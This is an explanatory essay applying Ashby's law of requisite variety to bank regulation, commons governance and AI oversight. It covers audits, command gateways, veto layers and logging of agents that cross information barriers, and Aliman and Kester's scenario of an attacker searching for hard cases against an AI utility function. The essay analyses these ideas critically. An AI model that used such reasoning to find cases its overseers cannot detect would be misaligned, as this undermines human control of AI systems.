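Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that a system can match its environment only if it has at least as much complexity as the environment at every scale. A single national policy can't match the needs of the schools, because it has only 1 bit at scale 1 and the schools need 2. Towns that decide independently can't match the needs of trade, because they have 0 bits at scale 2. Ashby's single-scale law would not reveal the second failure, since the towns have 2 bits between them and trade needs only 1. The bits in each row add up to 2, which illustrates another of their results, that linking a system's parts increases its complexity at the larger scale but reduces it at the smaller scale.

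The theorem holds because, if a town's policy matches its needs, anyone who knows the policy can work out the needs. Two towns' policies must therefore share whatever the towns' needs share.

Like Ashby's law, the theorem gives only a necessary condition. It also doesn't explain how policies come to be linked. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that two unconnected thermostats in separate rooms will switch on together if the rooms get cold at the same time. Two towns that face the same shock might likewise respond alike without a national government, so the theorem doesn't prove that a central authority is necessary.

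There is a reasonable case for having authorities of different sizes regulate AI. A flaw in a general-purpose model could appear in thousands of products, and the European Commission can reach all of them by acting on the model. When a hospital's booking assistant confuses two clinics, someone at the hospital needs to change the settings. Neither the Commission nor the hospital has to be as complex as the model.

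Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share water, fish and forests, had already made an institutional version of this argument. Her 1995 essay "Designing Complexity to Govern Complexity" applies the popular form of Ashby's law to biodiversity. She writes that a system for governing complex biological processes needs as much variety in its actions as those processes have. She calls this "a tall order" and proposes to meet it with many small, largely self-governing units nested inside larger ones. She argues that uniform rules for a whole country rarely suit the particular river or forest where people apply them.

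Ostrom's best evidence comes from irrigation systems and other shared resources that communities have maintained for a very long time. Their rules differ from place to place, which she thinks is partly why the systems last. But the individual rules are often simple. In some systems, farmers take turns using the water. The next farmer waits by the canal, which discourages the current one from running over time, and the current farmer's presence discourages the next from starting early. Supervision therefore takes almost no extra effort. The variety comes from the many farmers who can see the water and each other, and a ministry couldn't get the same result by writing more rules.

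Her principle still overstates Ashby's law. A forest may contain a thousand species but face only one serious threat, such as a logging company, which a single ban could stop. Her design principles also come from arrangements that survived, so they don't show how often similar arrangements failed. Even so, her essay supports the case for many local overseers of AI better than the case for a longer rulebook.

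### A simple rule for banks

Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012) drew what sounds like the opposite lesson from the financial crisis. Their paper, *The dog and the frisbee*, argued that decades of increasingly complex bank regulation may have made crises harder to control. The Bank of England's press notice about the paper, also titled *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), quotes Andrew Haldane as saying, "you do not fight complexity with complexity."

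The title of Haldane and Madouros's paper refers to a rule of thumb. They explain that a dog chasing a frisbee runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. People do the same, and neither they nor the dog need to know any physics.

Their evidence about banks concerns measures of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The simplest measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. Suppose a bank has £4 of capital and £100 of assets, half of them government bonds. Its leverage ratio is 4%. If the bonds have a weight of zero and the other assets count in full, its risk-weighted ratio is 8%.

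Haldane and Madouros asked which measures would have predicted which banks got into trouble. According to Rogers, in *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane*, their sample was 100 of the world's most active banks at the end of 2006, 37 of which later needed public aid. The leverage ratio predicted trouble better than the risk-weighted measures. Narrow measures of capital, based on shareholders' equity, did better than broader ones, and simple measures based on market prices did better than those based on accounts. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, found the evidence persuasive.

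Later research supports a more limited conclusion. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, but both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman and colleagues also found that simple indicators often did better for large banks in the crisis. Their simulations suggest that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when there is little data and extreme events are relatively common. A complex model can fit chance patterns in a small sample and then predict the next crisis poorly.

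All of this is consistent with Ashby's law. Sorting banks into those that will need aid and those that won't takes at most one bit per bank, or about 0.95 bits when 37 out of 100 need it. A single ratio with a single cut-off has enough variety for that. Thousands of risk weights help only if they carry information about the actual risks. This was a test of prediction, so it didn't measure how well either ratio works as a rule once banks know that supervisors are watching it.

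The dog doesn't violate Ashby's law either. It follows a short rule, but it can run at many speeds and chooses among them by watching the frisbee. A capital requirement works more like the tortoise's shell. A bank with capital equal to 5% of its assets can absorb a loss of up to 5%, whether the loss came from mortgages, fraud or a bad bet on the yen. But the paper does contradict the slogan that complex systems need complex rules.

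But simple rules can distinguish too few cases. Basel I, an early international agreement on bank capital, had only a few risk weights. According to a central banker's speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, critics felt that this let banks move their risks into categories that required less capital. Its successor, Basel II, allowed banks to calculate weights with their own models, and the number of weights at a large bank rose from five to hundreds or more. The leverage ratio distinguishes even fewer cases than Basel I did, since a bank can swap government bonds for speculative loans without changing it. Haldane proposed keeping the risk-weighted ratios and giving the leverage ratio equal standing.

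Haldane also didn't think that a shorter rulebook meant less supervision. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, called the speech "widely misunderstood" after the *Wall Street Journal* took it as a case against hiring more examiners. The Bank of England notice says that a smaller rulebook would need more experienced supervisors who rely more on judgement. Much of the variety would then come from the supervisors, who can treat two banks differently for reasons nobody wrote down in advance. Haldane also considered charging banks for their complexity to encourage them to simplify, which in Ashby's terms could reduce the number of disturbances supervisors have to deal with.

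### One sentence and a thousand firms

A legislature could go further and leave nearly all the variety to the firms it regulates. For example, a one-sentence law could require whoever runs an AI agent to pay for any harm it causes. The law would set the target, and the firms would be the regulators in Ashby's sense. If a thousand firms each chose among eight precautions, together they would have 3,000 bits of variety in their responses, and each firm probably knows its own agents better than the legislature does.

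This works only if the firms have a reason to pursue the target. A firm worth €10 million that risks causing €1 billion of harm stands to lose only 1% of that amount. Compulsory insurance might help, and it wouldn't need a long statute either. Money can't make up for some harms, though, and a legislature may prefer to ban whatever causes them. People who are harmed also have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which may be difficult if the firm keeps poor records.

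Janssen gives an example of how poor records could defeat such a claim. One agent in a company is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Neither action is a breach by itself, but it would be a breach if information from the documents reached the traders. A log of who did what and when can't show whether that happened. The log also has to record where the message's contents came from and which side of the information barrier each agent was on. Janssen predicts that more logging without this information will bring less and less benefit. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but he has no results yet.

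### An audit that happens once

Janssen claims in his report that a one-off audit is "in the wrong class" for a fleet of agents, which keeps producing new behaviour. He marks this claim as "supporting", meaning that his main conclusion would survive without it.

Ashby's information version of the law makes the claim more precise. An auditor's verdict can reduce uncertainty about later events only to the extent that it carries information about them. If the agents' future choices depend on documents and messages that don't exist yet, the verdict can't carry information about those choices, however long the audit report is. The conclusion follows from the law if we also assume that the auditor can't foresee the behaviour that matters and that little passive blocking is in place.

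That premise is false for many things an auditor might check. An annual inspection of a car's brakes is useful because brakes wear out slowly. An annual check that an agent has a working off switch, or of whether it has permission to move money, is useful for the same reason if those facts rarely change. The auditor can also refuse to approve the fleet, a single response that stops everything the agents would have done. Or the auditor can insist on a gateway that checks every command from then on, and so get a year of corrections from one choice, as the owner of the mains stabiliser does. Janssen's claim allows for the gateway, because he objects only to an audit that is the sole form of oversight.

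Telukunta and colleagues repeated the claim a month later. They kept the word "sole" and credited the argument to him, but left out his warning that it was not an information-theoretic proof. They also changed "wrong class" to "wrong variety class", which sounds more like the result of a measurement.

Parts of the caveat appear elsewhere in the CASE Framework. Telukunta and colleagues describe earlier applications of Ashby to AI governance, including Janssen's, as qualitative, but they present this as a shortcoming that their own inequality corrects. Near the end they concede that their equations state conditions and don't derive closed-form results, and that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate. A reader of the whole paper could therefore piece together most of what Janssen put in one sentence, but none of it appears in the section on oversight.

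They also cite Janssen for a gap that they say the literature "explicitly documents": a shortage of variety can look like information overload. The closest thing in his report is the untested prediction about logging. They also missed his advice to check the dates in the AI Act. Writing on 12 August 2026, they describe its human-oversight requirement as enforceable for high-risk systems from that month, but an amending law had already postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

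## Does ethical AI need the variety of human morality?

Some writers on AI ethics treat the AI as the regulator rather than the source of disturbances. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) want society to write a utility function for AI systems, which is a rule that scores every possibility so that the AI can choose the highest-scoring one. They argue that the function will violate people's moral intuitions unless it models those intuitions and reflects their variety.

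### An attacker looking for hard cases

Aliman and Kester treat this as a security problem. They imagine an attacker who knows what people consider right and wrong, and who looks for something that the utility function scores as ethical but most people find appalling, or for a set of cases that it ranks in an order most people would reject. Citing Ashby, they conclude that designers can defend the function only by giving it more variety, which means encoding more relevant knowledge in it.

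They take that knowledge from neuroscience and psychology. They write that every moral judgement involves affect, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings are and how stirred up the person is. They also rely on Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see it as a deliberate agent harming a vulnerable person, called the "patient". What people see as harm depends partly on their culture and can change over time.

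Classical utilitarianism leaves out most of this because it scores only outcomes. Its function is U(s'), where s' is the resulting state of the world. Aliman and Kester propose U_x(s, a, s'), the score that person x gives to a change from state s to state s' through action a. For example, a man whose kidney is now in another man's body may have donated it, or a gang may have cut it out of him. If s' records only who has which organs, U(s') gives both cases the same score, while U_x(s, a, s') can give them different scores because the actions differ.

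### More inputs or more responses?

Aliman and Kester don't say which parts of their account are D, R and T, but a reader can infer this. D is the attacker's case. R is the utility function, and its move is its verdict on the case. T compares that verdict with what most people think. The outcome is a match or a mismatch, and only a match is acceptable.

Suppose there are a million cases and most people would approve of exactly half of them. Approval and disapproval are then each the right verdict for 500,000 cases, so c ≥ r/(k·a) gives a minimum of two responses. U(s') already has two. Since it returns a number, it also has enough different scores for any ranking.

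So U(s') has enough responses, but in the kidney example it lacks the information to distinguish the donor from the victim. Adding s and a to its inputs is like giving a regulator a better sensor, which can help a great deal but doesn't give the regulator more responses.

The advantage also depends on what the description of the outcome leaves out. If s' includes whether the first man consented, U(s') can separate the two cases by itself. In Aliman and Kester's mathematics, a state is a list of values for all the measurable parameters that society considers relevant. These can include facts about the agent and the patient, so a function of s' alone could use them too.

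The same test applies to feelings. If people feel disgust at a theft simply because it is a theft, the only input the function needs is that a theft took place. It needs information about feelings only where people's judgements vary with their feelings while the other facts stay the same. Adding an irrelevant input, such as the phase of the moon, would also give the function more distinct inputs, but it would not improve the verdicts. A new input can also give the attacker something new to fake, such as a patient's suffering.

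More knowledge isn't the only defence, either. The function could send unfamiliar cases to a person, as the company's gateway could with unusual commands.

Aliman and Kester themselves suggest another way to lower r, although they had assumed that the utility function has no influence on the variety of human morality. They imagine a society where people and AI systems promote everyone's well-being. Its members would have more similar experiences, so their moral judgements might grow more alike, and the function would have less variety to reflect. They call this "conceivable" but give no evidence for it, and contented people could still disagree about moral questions such as eating meat.

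### Adding up the judges

U_x gives a separate score for each person, but an AI serving a whole society needs a single score. Aliman and Kester get one by adding:

U_Total(s, a, s') = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each C is a cluster of measurable parameters. Person n divides a total weight of 1 among the clusters and picks a curve f for each that sets how the score rises or falls with the measurements. Aliman and Kester compare this to voting.

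Adding the scores throws away most of the variety they were meant to capture. Suppose ten people each approve (+1) or disapprove (−1) of an act. There are 1,024 possible patterns of opinion, or 10 bits, but only 11 possible totals. If all the patterns are equally likely, the total has an entropy of about 2.7 bits. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a related criticism of training AI on average human preferences, which hides legitimate differences between people and groups.

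But the function doesn't need the lost bits to defeat the attacker. Aliman and Kester define a correct verdict as the one that agrees with most people, and a majority's yes or no carries at most one bit, however many people vote. So the function can meet their standard by tracking the majority, without reflecting the variety of human morality.

U_Total can fail even to match the majority's judgment. Suppose six of the ten people approve mildly, at +0.1 each, and four object strongly, at −0.9 each. The total is −3, so the AI treats the act as bad although most people approve of it. The attacker is looking for this sort of case. Aliman and Kester could reasonably reply that strong feelings should count for more, but then the majority is no longer the standard of correctness.

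*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that combining many conflicting values into one best ranking has well-known limits. Adding up scores avoids some of these limits, but only by assuming that a score of 0.9 from one person means as much as a 0.9 from another.

Aliman and Kester leave experiments to future work. They suggest showing people simulated events, as films or in virtual reality, and measuring how pleasant they find the experience from moment to moment. This may not measure whether people think an event is morally right, since a just punishment can be unpleasant to watch.

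Their argument supports only a fairly modest claim. If people judge two cases differently, and neither verdict is acceptable for both, a function that can't distinguish the cases will get one of them wrong. Which facts it needs to distinguish them is a question for moral psychology.

### Mick Ashby's nine requirements

Mick Ashby is Ross Ashby's grandson, according to the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*. His 2020 "ethical regulator theorem" doesn't require a machine to reflect the variety of human morality. He uses "ethical" to mean acceptable in a particular society, and wants lawmakers to settle moral dilemmas in advance and publish the answers as software modules. A self-driving car entering India would load the Indian traffic module, which includes a rule against hitting cows. He accepts that a machine built this way might obey evil laws, and leaves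 that problem to politics.

The theorem lists nine requirements. Six make a regulator effective:

- a purpose, with clearly ranked goals
- truth about the past and present
- variety of possible actions
- predictability of what those actions will do
- intelligence to choose the best one
- influence on the system it regulates

An ethical regulator also needs ethics (clearly ranked rules), integrity (resistance to tampering) and transparency, so that others can prove afterwards that it acted ethically.

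Mick Ashby claims that these nine are necessary and sufficient. To prove that they are necessary, he asks whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without each one, and calls the answers "rather obvious". They are less obvious than he suggests, because in one of his grandfather's exercises the player R can win every time by playing the same column, whatever D does. R then needs neither true information about the present nor a variety of actions. Only the person who chose the column needed to know the table.

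He argues that the list is sufficient because none of the effective or ethical systems he has considered relies on anything outside it. If someone finds a missing requirement, he will add it and claim sufficiency again. He admits that nobody can prove there are no exceptions. The list may be a good checklist, but his argument isn't a proof in the sense that Ross Ashby's row-by-row argument is.

Only the third item comes from the law of requisite variety. Mick Ashby states the law in its popular form, requiring actions "as rich as the range of potential disturbances", so the exceptions to that form also apply to this item. But he also says that people often overstate the law by claiming that whichever part of a system has the most variety will control it. A robber with a gun has hardly more possible actions than an unarmed one, but much more influence over his victims. Mick Ashby avoids treating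 variety as a measure of influence or intelligence by listing them separately.

His treatment of ethics is less convincing. He multiplies the six requirements to get a regulator's effectiveness. For an ethical regulator, he replaces "variety" with "variety minus ethics", because ethical rules remove options. He doesn't expect anyone to put meaningful numbers into the formula, but even as a rough picture it suggests that every forbidden action makes the regulator less effective. But under Ashby's law, losing an action makes a regulator less effective only if the regulator needed it. For example, a politician who refuses to lie is at a disadvantage only where lying would win something that honest campaigning can't.

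The archive describes a later design in which a separate layer of the machine predicts the likely results of each intended action and vetoes any that society would find unacceptable. According to the archive, this could make an AI or a company "incapable of breaking laws without immediate detection". As with the company's gateway, the hard part is knowing what to block. If the layer fails to foresee a harm, it will let the action through undetected.

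Mick Ashby's own case study, the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how important information is. The aircraft had a system that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in 2018, the system forced the aircraft into a dive and 189 people died. A second sensor might have saved the flight, but more possible responses would not have, because the system could already leave the nose alone.

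### From variety to diversity

The best link between Ashby's law and social diversity is probably that a varied group of people can work like a second sensor. Many writers instead treat "variety" and "diversity" as near synonyms. Even the Principia Cybernetica Web entry, which corrects the popular version of the law, advises systems to maximise their "internal variety (or diversity)". Mick Ashby makes the good point against such advice that a spacecraft with every possible type of engine would be heavier and more expensive, and would have more parts that could fail.

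Pangaro's *#NewMacyMeetings Manifesto* (2021) applies the idea to AI. It calls for a series of conversations, hosted at first by the American Society for Cybernetics, with "Today's AI" as the first topic. A footnote defines variety as the capacities that let a system act on its intentions. It adds that "similarly" a wider range of ethnic backgrounds, cultures, genders and ages greatly expands the situations a system can respond to, and cites Ashby's book. But Ashby's book is about moves in a game, and the footnote connects moves to backgrounds only with the word "similarly".

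*On Diversity as a Cybernetic Necessity* (Jose, 2025) calls diversity a "cybernetic imperative" for societies, organisations and AI systems. It simplifies Ashby's law to "Without variation, a system can't absorb disturbance", but a tortoise's shell absorbs disturbances without varying. An entry on Ashby's book in an online library about psychological safety mistakenly calls it "arithmetically impossible" for a narrow, homogeneous group to regulate a varied organisation. The entry then supplies the correction by warning that managers often use "variety" as a loose synonym for diversity of background.

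A small example shows when background matters. Suppose a hospital's symptom checker has one of four equally likely faults: it misses rashes on dark skin, misunderstands a dialect word for pain, miscalculates children's doses, or overlooks drugs that older people often take together. Each fault needs its own repair, so the team that looks after the program needs at least four responses to choose from, but it can try only one.

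| Team | Faults it can tell apart | What it can do | Chooses the right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar backgrounds | Children's doses from the other three | Order any repair | Half the time |
| Different backgrounds | All four | Order any repair | Always |
| Different backgrounds | All four | Only release or withhold the program | Never |
| Similar backgrounds, with a test that names the fault | All four | Order any repair | Always |

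The first team recognises one fault and has to guess among three repairs for the rest. The second does better because its members notice different things and can act on them. The third notices as much as the second but cannot order a repair. If withholding the program is acceptable, one response is enough. The fourth team is no more diverse than the first but has a better test.

So different backgrounds add variety in Ashby's sense only if they lead people to respond differently to different disturbances. Whether they do in a real company is an empirical question. Colleagues from four countries who trained on the same course may overlook the same faults, while a nurse and an engineer from the same street may not. CSIRO's *Diverse Team*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, claims that a diverse project team can "effectively eliminate bias" in AI systems. Even the second team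 in the table couldn't promise that, because the program might have a fifth fault that none of its members would recognise.

Plural values raise a different problem, because values help decide which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose a chatbot can give five answers to a question. One user accepts answers 1 to 3, another 2 to 4, and a third 3 to 5. Only answer 3 satisfies them all. Adding people with different values shrinks the target (the set of answers everyone accepts) and makes the chatbot's task harder, without giving it any new answers. If each user can have a separate answer, the task gets easier, but the chatbot needs to know who is asking. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes recent work that takes this approach by letting different stakeholders set their own targets.

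Some good reasons for wanting plural values in AI don't depend on Ashby's law. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues that people need to adapt AI systems to different uses and values, and that training on average preferences treats real disagreement as noise. It adds that many modern societies value accepting competing views for its own sake. People may also think it fair that those who live with an AI system's decisions have a say in its design, and they could still think so even if a homogeneous team with a good test found just as many faults.
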